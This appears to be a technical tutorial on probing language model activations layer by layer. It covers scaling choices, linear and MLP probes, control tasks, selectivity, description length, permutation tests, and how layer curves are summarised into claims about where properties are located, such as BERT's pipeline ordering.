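At the input layer, no information has yet moved between words, so the models' use of context can't explain the large gaps for RoBERTa, Gemma and Qwen3. Tokenisation is a likelier cause. Many models treat a word with a space before it as a different token from the same letters at the start of a text, so an isolated word may break into unusual fragments. The first few layers then have to combine these fragments, which makes the curve rise steeply and peak later. If so, the property seems to be located in a later layer partly because the isolated word has no space before it.

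To compare the order in which features become accessible, the paper computed a centre of mass for each feature's profile:

COM = Σ (l/L) Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l)

Here *L* is the number of layers and Δ(l) is the selectivity at layer *l* minus the lowest selectivity at any layer. With averaged vectors, frequency came early, followed by pleasantness and sensory qualities. Rank correlations between pairs of models' orderings ranged from 0.23 to 0.99, although the paper's text gives a minimum above 0.30. With isolated words, the correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.96, so some pairs of models had no common ordering.

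With all three methods, no model's average score across the features peaked at its final layer. But the share of peaks close to the end depended on the choice of score. In the BERT-style models, the last fifth of the layers contained 7% of the peaks in selectivity but 30% of the peaks in raw R².

### Bare text or text inside an instruction

Suppose a researcher gives a model an essay followed by *Rate this essay from 1 to 6. Score:* and records the vector at the final colon. The model is about to produce a digit, so its late layers have to favour one. A probe trained to predict the teacher's mark can do well by decoding the mark the model is about to give. This is useful for studying how the model judges essays, but it doesn't show that the model estimates an essay's quality when it processes one without being asked for a rating. The prompt also makes the probe's accuracy more likely to peak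 in the late layers, because the model prepares its answer there.

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) records activations at this position, which suits a study of the ratings themselves. In *Activations as Features* (2025), Chi and colleagues compared probes for essays with and without the instruction.

In a left-to-right model, an instruction can change the activations of every token after it, but none before it. If the instruction comes after the essay, researchers can therefore record activations at the last token of the essay and the last token of the prompt to separate what the model computed while processing the text from what it computed to answer.

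Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, measured how far such alterations reach by running 100 queries through 17 chat models, with and without a preceding instruction, and comparing the activations at each layer. They counted a layer as changed if the similarity fell below 0.95, using a score from 0 to 1 that ignores rotation and overall scaling. In the 14 smaller models, persona instructions changed 50% of layers on average, formatting instructions 45%, and minimal instructions 5%. The changed layers formed contiguous bands, so an instruction such as "you are an experienced examiner" could affect a probe's scores much more in some layers than in others. Linear probes could also identify the type of instruction at every layer, so using different instructions for different labels would introduce a confound.

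The model's task can affect the results as much as the wording does. Earlier studies had models act out a persona and located personality in the middle-to-upper or deeper layers. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) instead had models process questionnaire items about personality. It found a different layer profile, which it attributes mainly to the change of task.

Some prompts are meant to make the last token a better summary. One method asks the model what a sentence "means in one word" and records the state at the end of the prompt. This produces usable sentence vectors without training, but it may be a poor choice for style. For the sentence about the aunt's letters, the word would probably be *boredom*, which leaves out the hedging.

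### Raw, standardised or length-normalised vectors

The last step is to decide on a scale. Raw vectors keep the model's own numbers. Standardising subtracts each coordinate's mean μ over the training texts and divides by its standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Length normalisation divides each vector by its own length, x / ‖x‖, which keeps only its direction. This loses information if the length is related to the property.

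Scale matters because a few coordinates can be far larger than the rest. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) studied these outlier dimensions in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all with 768 coordinates per vector. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

A two-dimensional example shows what this does to distances. Suppose the first coordinate is an outlier that mostly reflects punctuation, and the second reflects formality:

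| Text | Raw | Standardised |
|---|---|---|
| Formal A | (194, 1) | (1.4, 1) |
| Formal B | (178, 1) | (−0.2, 1) |
| Informal C | (182, −1) | (0.2, −1) |
| Informal D | (166, −1) | (−1.4, −1) |

In the raw data, A is 16 units from B and 12.2 from C, and every text's nearest neighbour has the other style. The cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors, is above 0.9999 for every pair, so by that measure all four texts look alike. The first coordinate has a mean of 180 and a standard deviation of 10, and the second has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After standardising both coordinates, A is 1.6 from B and 2.3 from C, and every text's nearest neighbour has the same style.

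Many probes are also affected, because they penalise the sum of their squared weights. In the raw data, a weight of 0.1 on the first coordinate affects the score for a typical text as much as a weight of 1 on the second, but incurs a hundredth of the penalty. If the outlier predicts the label even slightly, the probe will tend to rely on it. Length normalisation shrinks the second coordinate to about ±0.0055. The styles are still separable, but the probe needs a weight about 180 times larger, which incurs about 32,400 times the penalty. Batra and colleagues note that large weights on weak directions can also amplify noise. If the size of the activations varies between layers, the same penalty is stricter in some layers than in others, which alone can move the peak.

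Timkey and van Schijndel found that standardising activations can change which layers seem to match human judgements best. They compared the cosine similarity of word vectors with people's ratings of how similar the words are. On raw vectors, the agreement fell in the last layers, as earlier researchers had reported. After standardising, agreement in the late layers was as high as in the middle ones or higher, so a few coordinates had caused the decline. Those coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. Setting them to zero barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet, although these coordinates dominated the distances between vectors.

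Standardising also has a drawback: it enlarges coordinates that hardly vary and may contain only noise. No scaling is neutral, and the choice can change the results of studies that rank properties by depth. *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models* (Bouwens, 2026) trained 128 linear probes on the residual streams of four chat models to find where 16 categories of task become decodable. It used only 215 prompts, or about 13 per category. Some categories, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, became decodable earlier than others, but the exact order depended on the scaling. The order from standardised activations had a rank correlation of 0.287 with the order from raw activations and 0.101 with the order from length-normalised ones, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

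Having only 16 categories adds to the uncertainty. Bouwens calculates that the study has an 80% chance of detecting agreement between two models if the true rank correlation is about 0.65, and could easily miss weaker agreement. Bouwens therefore compares only early, middle and late bins and makes no claim about exact layers. A category near the edge of a bin may still change bins when the scaling changes, so it is worth repeating the analysis with each scaling before assigning the category to a bin.

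## Training a probe at each layer and checking it with controls

With one vector per text and layer, the researcher can train the probes. The procedure has five steps.

1. Divide the texts into training, validation and test sets, keeping each source whole.
2. At each layer, standardise all three sets with the means and standard deviations of the training texts.
3. Train a separate probe at each layer with several settings, such as different penalties on large weights, and keep the setting with the best validation score.
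4. If the study needs a single best layer, choose it by validation score as well.
5. Score the finished probes on the test set once.

If a researcher picks the layer by its test score, the reported score will be too high on average, because the best of 32 test scores is partly luck. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Correctness Is a Direction*, where they looked for a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. They chose among seven depths using a 20% validation split and reported accuracy on the other 80%.

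### Two linear probes and how to score them

Ridge regression suits a property measured in numbers, such as an essay's mark. Let X be a matrix of standardised activations from one layer, with a row for each training text, and let y be the list of marks minus their mean. The probe's weights w minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

and have an exact solution:

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The first term is the squared error on the training texts. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. The penalty matters because there are usually more coordinates than texts. With 500 essays and 4,096 coordinates, infinitely many sets of weights can reproduce the training marks exactly, even if the marks are random. Most of these sets would predict new essays badly.

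Logistic regression suits a property with two classes, such as formal and informal. It turns the weighted sum into a probability:

P(formal | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

With formal texts labelled +1 and informal ones −1, training minimises

Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖²

A text far on the correct side of the boundary adds almost nothing to this sum, while one far on the wrong side adds a lot. The solution has no exact formula, so a computer approximates it step by step. An even simpler probe uses the difference between the two classes' mean vectors as its direction. When Armstrong and colleagues trained this probe and logistic regression on the same fifty questions, their accuracies differed by at most 2.1 percentage points.

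The right score depends on the label. Accuracy works for unordered classes of similar size. But if 90% of the texts are informal, a probe that always predicts "informal" is 90% accurate, so accuracy should be compared with the share of the largest class. Accuracy can also hide failures on rare classes. In the English data of *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), superlatives such as *dullest* make up 0.5% of the words. Averaged over layers, linear probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct correctly classified 96.5% of singular nouns but only 63.0% of superlatives.

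For numerical labels the usual score is R², the share of variance explained:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the mean label. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the mean, and it can be negative on held-out texts. For grades on a short scale, QWK is usually better than accuracy. If an essay deserves a 5, accuracy counts predictions of 4 and 1 as equally wrong, while QWK gives the prediction of 1 sixteen times the weight as an error.

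### How large a probe should be

Both of these probes are linear. Many researchers instead train a small neural network, an MLP like those inside a transformer, which can also detect properties that no weighted sum reveals. Suppose two coordinates are each +1 or −1, and the label is whether they match. No straight line separates the matching cases from the others, so a linear probe would fail, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the property is missing.

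The extra flexibility creates the opposite risk. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a language model that preceded BERT. The vectors have 1,024 coordinates and the texts use 45 part-of-speech tags, so a linear probe has about 46,000 weights. An MLP with a hidden layer of 1,000 units has more than a million, which is enough to identify each word from its vector and output the tag it had in training. High accuracy would then show that the vectors identify words, but not that ELMo represents parts of speech.

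### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang used a control task to measure this capacity for memorising. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so *cat* might always be tagged as a verb and *the* as an adjective. The random tags had roughly the same frequencies as the real ones. Because the random tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can only do well by recognising each word and remembering its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

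| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP gained a tenth of a point on the real tags and over 21 points on the random ones, so it used nearly all of its extra capacity to memorise. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units barely lowered its accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help.

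A linear probe is not always enough. When Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict which word each word depends on grammatically, the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words scored 89.0% and an MLP with two hidden layers scored 93.9%. They concluded that the simpler probe could not extract some of the information about syntax. It is sensible to report results from both kinds of probe, with their control scores. Pimentel and colleagues, who favour the most accurate probe available, object that selectivity penalises memorisation for no good reason, since knowing a language includes remembering words.

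*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions another assumption, that only the probe can learn the control task. It replaces the separate classifier with a prompt, and its other experiments suggested that prompting learned less of the task by itself than ordinary probes do. Prompting still scored 74.48% on random tags, possibly because the activations contain the identity of each word, which is useful for the control task.

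Accuracy and selectivity can rank layers differently. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). The second layer was more selective only because accuracy on the control task's random tags was six points lower there. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so the probe must rely more on other features. But the result doesn't show that parts of speech are easier to read there. Selectivity can rise across layers while accuracy stays flat, so the real and control scores are worth plotting separately.

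High selectivity doesn't rule out confounds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. That claim is too strong, because a confound such as topic also makes the real labels easier to predict than random ones.

Style and quality are also hard to control for because, as Belinkov notes, it is unclear how to construct control tasks for properties of whole sentences. A probe can memorise the random tags of words in training and use them in the test because the same words recur. An essay normally occurs only once, so if each essay has its own random label, even a probe that memorises perfectly will score at chance on new essays, and the control doesn't measure how much the probe can memorise.

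One solution is to randomise labels for something that does recur. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To measure how well a probe could do this, the first control gave all activations from the same position one random label. The second control shuffled the real labels within each position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat the second control in all 50 cases at the layers studied, by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in the other. For essays, the first control would give all answers to the same prompt one random grade, and the second would shuffle the real grades among those answers.

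### Description length

Selectivity compares two final scores. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its score. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5, about 0.15 bits when p is 0.9, and about 3.3 bits when p is 0.1.

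Bob doesn't have a trained probe at the start. In the version that Voita and Titov call the online code, Alice sends the first block of labels without one. Both then train the same probe on those labels, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With K classes and blocks ending at t₁, t₂ and so on, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁)

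where pᵢ is the probability from a probe trained on the first tᵢ labels.

Suppose a researcher has 800 texts, half formal and half informal, and compares two layers. The last two columns give invented but plausible costs:

| Texts sent | Probe trained on | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 100 × 1 = 100 bits | 100 × 1 = 100 bits |
| 101–200 | 100 texts | 100 × 0.4 = 40 bits | 100 × 0.9 = 90 bits |
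| 201–400 | 200 texts | 200 × 0.25 = 50 bits | 200 × 0.6 = 120 bits |
| 401–800 | 400 texts | 400 × 0.2 = 80 bits | 400 × 0.2 = 80 bits |
| Total | | 270 bits | 390 bits |

Without a probe, encoding the labels would take 800 bits. After training on 400 texts, the probes do equally well at both layers, so comparing final scores would show no difference. Layer A has a shorter code because its probe learned the distinction from fewer examples. Description length is therefore one way to measure how easy a property is to extract.

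Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo with real and random part-of-speech tags, using an MLP with two hidden layers. They had about 950,000 training labels, which would take more than 5,000 kilobits to send without a probe.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbits | 302 kbits |
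| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbits | 515 kbits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbits | 717 kbits |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, probably because a word like *love* has the same vector there whether it is a noun or a verb, while its random tag never changes. Even so, the random tags took nearly twice as many bits to encode, because the probe had to learn them word by word.

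Description length was also more stable than accuracy across random seeds. Accuracy was higher at layer 1 with one seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and at layer 2 with another (97.48% against 97.38%), while description length ranked the layers in the same order with all five seeds. A second method, which counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights directly, produced similar results.

The measure still depends on the probe, the number of texts and the choice of blocks, so code lengths from different studies are hard to compare. A short code can also result from a confound.

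### Inflection and lexeme in 25 models

Li and Subramani used control tasks to compare two properties of words, inflection and lexeme, in 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, and in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. Inflection is a word's grammatical form, such as plural or past tense. A lexeme is the dictionary word to which a form belongs. *Walked* shares a lexeme with *walk* and an inflection with *jumped*. They ran whole sentences through each model, took the residual-stream vector at the last token of the target word, and trained a ridge probe and a small MLP at every layer. To classify with ridge regression, they gave each class its own column of zeros and ones and chose the class with the highest prediction.

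Inflection remained easy to read at every layer. In English, the linear probes' accuracy for inflection stayed between about 0.9 and 1.0, and Li and Subramani give a typical selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6. Accuracy for English lexemes began at 0.8 to 1.0 and fell with depth, to 0.507 in the last layer of base BERT and 0.749 in the last layer of Llama-3-8B. Selectivity for lexemes was close to zero, at most about 0.18 with linear probes. Li and Subramani conclude that the high early accuracy for lexemes mostly reflects surface correlations.

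This control may be unsuitable for lexemes, however, because it gives each word form a random label, and the form already almost determines the lexeme. The English data contain 11,720 forms and 7,848 lexemes, or about 1.5 forms per lexeme. The Chinese data contain 11,237 forms and 11,184 lexemes, so the real task is little more than learning an arbitrary label for each form. Real and control accuracy should then be almost equal whatever the model represents, and selectivity in Chinese was about zero at every depth. Low selectivity here therefore can't distinguish a model that represents lexemes from one that represents only spellings.

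If this were the whole explanation, selectivity should be higher in languages with more forms per lexeme. Russian fits this prediction, with nearly three forms per lexeme and a selectivity of up to 0.22. Turkish has slightly more forms per lexeme, but its selectivity was near zero for linear probes on the Qwen models. A better test would be to train the probe on *walk* and *walks* and test it on *walked*, because memorising the training forms would not help with a form outside the training set.

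Selectivity for inflection was far below 0.4 at the embedding layer of several models, such as Llama-3-8B (0.041) and Pythia-6.9B (0.017). From the embedding layer to the last layer of Pythia-6.9B, accuracy on real inflections rose only from 0.942 to 0.953, while accuracy on random labels fell from 0.925 to 0.469. As in ELMo, selectivity rose mainly because individual words became harder to recognise. The probe could also have learned that words ending in *-ed* are usually past tense. Because this is a real regularity, learning it raises selectivity, even though it can be seen from the spelling alone.

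Some low scores at the embedding layer may come from tokenisation. A probe for Russian lexemes in Qwen2.5-7B had an accuracy of 0.315 at that layer and 0.960 a quarter of the way through the model. The probe used only the last token of each word, so at the embedding layer it had only the final fragment of any word split into several tokens. Information about the earlier fragments could reach that token only through attention in later layers.

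In both tasks, the linear probes were generally more selective than the MLPs, which agrees with the results for ELMo.

### Untrained models, embeddings and text-only classifiers

A control task tests the probe's capacity to memorise. Other baselines test whether the property comes from the trained model, and the simplest replaces the model's weights with random numbers. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's word vectors but passed them through an untrained network. A linear probe on the output still tagged 96.3% of words with the correct part of speech, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. Even an untrained network mixes the vectors of neighbouring words, which gives the probe some context.

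Voita and Titov ran a similar comparison on seven tasks. Probes for phrase type, such as noun phrase or verb phrase, were 75.9% accurate at the embedding layer, 77.6% at the first layer of a network with random weights and 86.4% at the first layer of the trained network. For parts of speech, the figures were 91.3%, 95.7% and 97.8%, so the random layer alone produced about two thirds of the gain over the embeddings. A clear rise in accuracy after the embedding layer may therefore owe little to what the model learned. Code lengths hardly changed between the first and second layers of the random network but differed between those of the trained one.

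Li and Subramani also probed versions of Pythia-6.9B saved during training. The first was saved after a single training step, so it is close to an untrained baseline. Inflection was already easy to predict from the earliest versions, and further training improved accuracy only slightly, so high accuracy for inflection is weak evidence that the model learned it. Selectivity rose quickly over the first few versions.

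The embedding layer also provides a baseline, since its vectors contain no information from other words. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, compared such vectors with those of four models that process context. Context improved predictions of syntax considerably but predictions of meaning only a little. For a property of a whole text, the equivalent baseline is the mean of the text's vectors at layer 0. If a probe for style does nearly as well there as at layer 15, word choice alone may explain its score.

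Text-only classifiers ignore the language model's activations. They may use word counts, short character sequences, or surface features such as essay length and word length, which predicted almost as well as the activations on unseen learner corpora. They need the same training and test texts as the probes and equally careful tuning.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for requests to an AI assistant. Their probes predicted whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes anything, as booking a flight does. All three answers had to be right for a prediction to count as correct, so random guessing gives 12.5%. They trained logistic regressions on 1,600 requests, using activations at the last token of the prompt in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and used validation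 data to choose the layer for each answer. One baseline used counts of words and word pairs, and another added short character sequences. A third used E5, a smaller model designed to summarise sentences as vectors.

| Input to the classifier | Main test, 920 requests | Misleading wording, 220 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, four models | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |
| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |
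| Word counts and character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| E5 sentence vectors | 84.1% | 37.3% |

On the main test, the probes beat the best baseline by only 6.5 to 8.8 points, so most of their accuracy was achievable without a large language model. The second test is more informative because its requests contain words that suggest a wrong answer. One request, for example, gives the number of cables listed in a report called "Current Stock" and then asks for that number. The title suggests a need to look up the current stock level, but the answer is in the request. All the classifiers did much worse on this test, including the probes, which evidently relied partly on the same cues. But the probes' lead over the best baseline grew to between 19.5 and 23.6 points, which is good evidence that the activations contain more information than the baselines could use.

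The second test may favour language models somewhat. GPT-5 wrote the requests, and Choo and colleagues kept only those that passed checks by Claude Sonnet 5, which also labelled them independently. Requests that language models misunderstand were probably less likely to remain.

The probes also classified requests more accurately than the models did when asked directly. When Choo and colleagues gave the four models the main test requests to classify, with four examples in the prompt, accuracy was between 54% and 69%. They call this pattern "structured but silent". The comparison is uneven, since the probes learned from 1,600 labelled requests. Choo and colleagues did not test whether the models use the information the probes detected when they choose a tool.

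### Testing the best layer against chance

When probes are trained at many layers, the best layer can score above chance even if the labels are meaningless. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes for correctness in medical question answering, then repeated the training with shuffled labels. With shuffled labels, the mean AUC over all layers was 0.488, close to the chance level of 0.5, but the best layer reached 0.622 in one case. The real labels gave 0.710 to 0.770, so the study's result holds up against this control. A best-layer AUC of 0.60 would not have been convincing, although it looks well above chance.

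A permutation test makes this comparison systematic. *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017) describes the procedure: the researcher shuffles the labels many times, recomputes the classifier's score each time, and checks how often the shuffled labels score as well as the real ones. In a layer study, the researcher also has to choose the best layer again after each shuffle, because testing many layers raises the chance of a false positive. If each of 32 layers had a 5% chance of a falsely significant result and the layers were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. Real layers share much of their content, so the true figure is lower, but it is hard to calculate.

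*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) shows how to avoid the calculation. The paper searched 29 layers for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, using matched pairs. In each shuffle, it randomly swapped the labels within pairs, reran the whole search and recorded the highest AUC at any layer, A_b. With A_obs as the highest AUC for the real labels and B as the number of shuffles, the p-value is

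p = (1 + number of shuffles with A_b ≥ A_obs) / (B + 1)

None of the 200 shuffles reached the real score, so p was 1/201 (about 0.005), the lowest value that 200 shuffles can give.

For each shuffle, the researcher should also repeat every other choice that depends on the labels. In one of its tests, *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) chose the penalty again in each of 1,000 shuffles. It also changed the labels in the same way for all items from the same scenario, because related items are not independent. Likewise, if an essay study gives each author a single label, the researcher should shuffle the labels between authors, so that all essays by one author still share a label. If grades differ between prompts, the researcher should shuffle them within each prompt. Shuffling across prompts would also break the link between prompt and grade, so a probe that detected only the prompt could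 appear to detect quality.

All this retraining can take a lot of computation, since 32 layers, five penalties and 1,000 shuffles require 160,000 probes. Ridge regression has a shortcut because the labels appear only at the end of the formula for w. The predictions for new texts are therefore a fixed matrix multiplied by y, so the researcher can compute that matrix once and multiply it by each set of shuffled labels. Logistic regression has no such matrix, so every shuffle requires new training. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses the ridge shortcut for a closely related linear probe. It also avoids the correction for many layers by specifying a single overall score in advance. Correction matters even more for attention heads, because testing 32 heads in each of 32 layers gives 1,024 chances of a high score by luck.

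## Turning layer scores into a claim about location

Once the probes have passed these checks, the researcher has a curve for each property, with a score for every layer. A claim such as "style peaks at layer 15" or "grammar comes before meaning" reduces each curve to a single layer. Different ways of doing this can put the same two properties in opposite orders.

### Peak, threshold and average layer

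Suppose probes for two properties give these scores in a small model, where layer 0 is the embedding layer:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property A | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Property B | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

The simplest summary is the peak, the layer with the highest score. B peaks at layer 3 and A at layer 4, so B comes first.

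A threshold rule locates a property at the first layer whose score reaches a set share of its peak, such as 95%. That threshold is 0.827 for A and 0.798 for B. Both properties reach their thresholds at layer 2, so the rule places them at the same layer.

An average layer weights each layer by how much it improves on the best score so far. A's gains at layers 1 to 5 are 0.20, 0.05, 0.01, 0.01 and 0, and B's are 0.05, 0.25, 0.04, 0 and 0:

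A: (1 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.01) / 0.27 = 1.37

B: (1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.04) / 0.34 = 1.97

A comes first by this measure. Most of A's improvement happens at layer 1, but tiny gains continue until layer 4, and A's score peaks at layer 4 only because of them.

The result also depends on the threshold. At 90% of the peak, A comes first (layer 1, against layer 2 for B), and at 99%, B comes first (layer 3, against layer 4 for A). A researcher who chose the threshold after seeing the curves could get any of the three results.

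*Where meaning lives* uses a different average, a centre of mass that weights each layer by the height of the curve above its lowest point instead of by the gain. Expressed in layers, it is 3.11 for A and 3.40 for B. The order is the same as with the gains, but both values are deeper because every layer where the property remains readable counts. If the model had six more layers and A's score stayed at 0.86 in all of them, A's centre of mass would move to 6.11, while its gain-weighted average would stay at 1.37. Long plateaus like this are common because the residual stream carries information forward.

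Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, found a reversal of this kind in real models. They probed seven 12-layer BERT models, each trained on a different language. In one experiment, they predicted parts of speech and separated words that had their most frequent tag from words that had a rarer one. For example, *saw* is usually a verb but is a noun in *a rusty saw*. They expected the rarer tags to emerge deeper because recognising them requires context.

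| Mean over seven models | Layer with the highest score | Layer with the largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Rarer tag | 6.1 | 1.3 |

Although the peaks matched the expectation, the gains contradicted it. This is probably because layer 1 is the first to use context, which helps most with words whose tags depend on context. Later layers then add small improvements that move the peak to a higher layer.

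Kunz and Kuhlmann recommend looking at both gains and peaks, but argue that gains fit the idea of a processing pipeline better. In an engineered pipeline, the part-of-speech tagger belongs at the stage where it adds the tags, even if later stages pass them on. Even a large gain is evidence only about decodability.

### The claim that BERT follows the classical pipeline

The best-known claim about the order of properties comes from *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019), which looked in BERT's layers for the sequence of stages that older language software often used. Such software tagged parts of speech, then analysed the grammar of the sentence, then identified who did what to whom, and finally linked expressions that refer to the same person, such as *she* and *my aunt*.

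They used edge probing, in which a probe receives the vectors for one or two stretches of text and predicts a label. It might have to predict "noun" from the vector for *letters*, or "subject" from the vectors for *letters* and *were*. They trained probes for eight tasks and summarised the results in two ways.

For one summary, the probe received a mixture of all the layers:

h(i) = γ Σ s(l) h(i, l)

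Here h(i, l) is the activation of token *i* at layer *l*, s(l) is the weight of that layer, and γ is an overall scale. Training sets the weights together with the rest of the probe, and a softmax function keeps them positive and makes them sum to one. The centre of gravity is the average layer under these weights:

centre of gravity = Σ l · s(l)

For the other summary, they trained a series of probes. The probe for layer *l* could mix only layers 0 to *l*, so each had access to one more layer than the one before. The gain from adding a layer and the resulting average are

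Δ(l) = Score(l) − Score(l − 1)

expected layer = Σ l · Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l)

The running best score in the example above is a crude substitute for these cumulative probes, which can still use an earlier layer if a new one doesn't help.

For the 24-layer version of BERT, the two summaries were:

| Task | Expected layer | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 3.4 | 11.7 |
| Constituents (types of phrase) | 3.8 | 13.1 |
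| Named entities (people, places and so on) | 4.6 | 13.2 |
| Dependencies (grammatical links between words) | 5.7 | 13.8 |
| Semantic roles (who did what to whom) | 6.5 | 13.6 |
| Relations (such as cause and effect) | 9.4 | 12.8 |
| Coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing) | 9.5 | 15.8 |
| Proto-roles (such as whether someone acted on purpose) | 9.9 | 12.7 |

Tenney, Das and Pavlick concluded that parts of speech come first in the layers, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The 12-layer version of the model gave the same general order at roughly the same relative depths.

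The expected layers support this order much better than the centres of gravity do. Six of the eight centres of gravity lie within about one layer of each other. Equal weights on layers 0 to 24 would give a centre of gravity of exactly 12, so the values for relations and proto-roles mean that the probe drew on nearly all layers about equally, not that these tasks are located halfway through the model. Tenney, Das and Pavlick noted that information about syntax was concentrated in fewer layers than information about meaning. The weights also depend on the scale of each layer's activations, because a layer with larger activations can contribute as much with a smaller weight.

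They also found that BERT did not follow the pipeline rigidly. In individual sentences, it often revised an early decision after later layers had settled a question of meaning. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked" Toronto, the probes first labelled *Toronto* as a place, then relabelled it as an organisation after identifying it as the thing being smoked.

### Other languages and finer categories

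de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, repeated the analysis in Dutch. They probed BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, and mBERT, a version trained on 104 languages, for parts of speech, dependencies, named entities and coreference. The order was roughly the same as in English. For parts of speech and dependencies they used both encyclopedia articles and news, and the mixing weights were much the same in each, so the pattern did not depend on one collection of texts.

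Next, de Vries and colleagues examined whether a single task has a single location. They trained part-of-speech probes on each of the 13 layers (including layer 0) of both models. All 26 probes were correct for 85% of the test words, so they analysed the 1,720 words that at least one probe got wrong. For closed word classes, such as pronouns and determiners, scores rose over about six layers and then stayed level. Nouns reached their best scores quickly, verbs kept improving for longer, and adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in later layers.

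Individual words could also become harder to classify and then easier again. BERTje's probes correctly labelled *Duitstalig* ("German-speaking") as an adjective in the early layers, mislabelled it as a proper noun in layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and labelled it correctly after that. Assigning "parts of speech" to a single layer therefore averages over words whose accuracy changes differently across layers. Selecting difficult words exaggerates these differences, since most words were easy to classify at every layer, but those easy words don't contribute to a peak in the scores.

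The named-entity results show another problem with thresholds. Accuracy ranged only from 0.979 to 0.991 across layers. A threshold of 95% of the peak would therefore place the property at layer 0, because most words are not names and are easy to classify as non-names. Measuring the threshold from a baseline score instead of from zero would avoid this.

### The distance between words

The eight tasks differ in how much text they span as well as in linguistic level. A probe can often identify a noun from one word, while coreference may connect words a paragraph apart. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) tested whether this distance could explain the order. They defined context length as the distance from the start of the earliest stretch of text in an example to the end of the latest one.

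Researchers first computed expected layers for seven of the tasks in 12-layer BERT, using only examples with a context length below a set limit. As they raised the limit, the expected layer rose for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations. A task's expected layer therefore depended partly on how many long examples its test data contained.

This can reverse the order of two properties, an effect called Simpson's paradox. Suppose named entities have an expected layer of 4 in short examples and 6 in long ones, while dependencies have 3 and 5. Dependencies come earlier at both lengths. But if 90% of the entity examples are short and 90% of the dependency examples are long, the averages are 4.2 for entities and 4.8 for dependencies, so dependencies seem to come later.

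Slobodkin and colleagues found the same pattern for these two tasks. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities in every range of lengths, but the order reversed when they compared dependencies with a context length of at least 9 to entities with lengths from 3 to 5.

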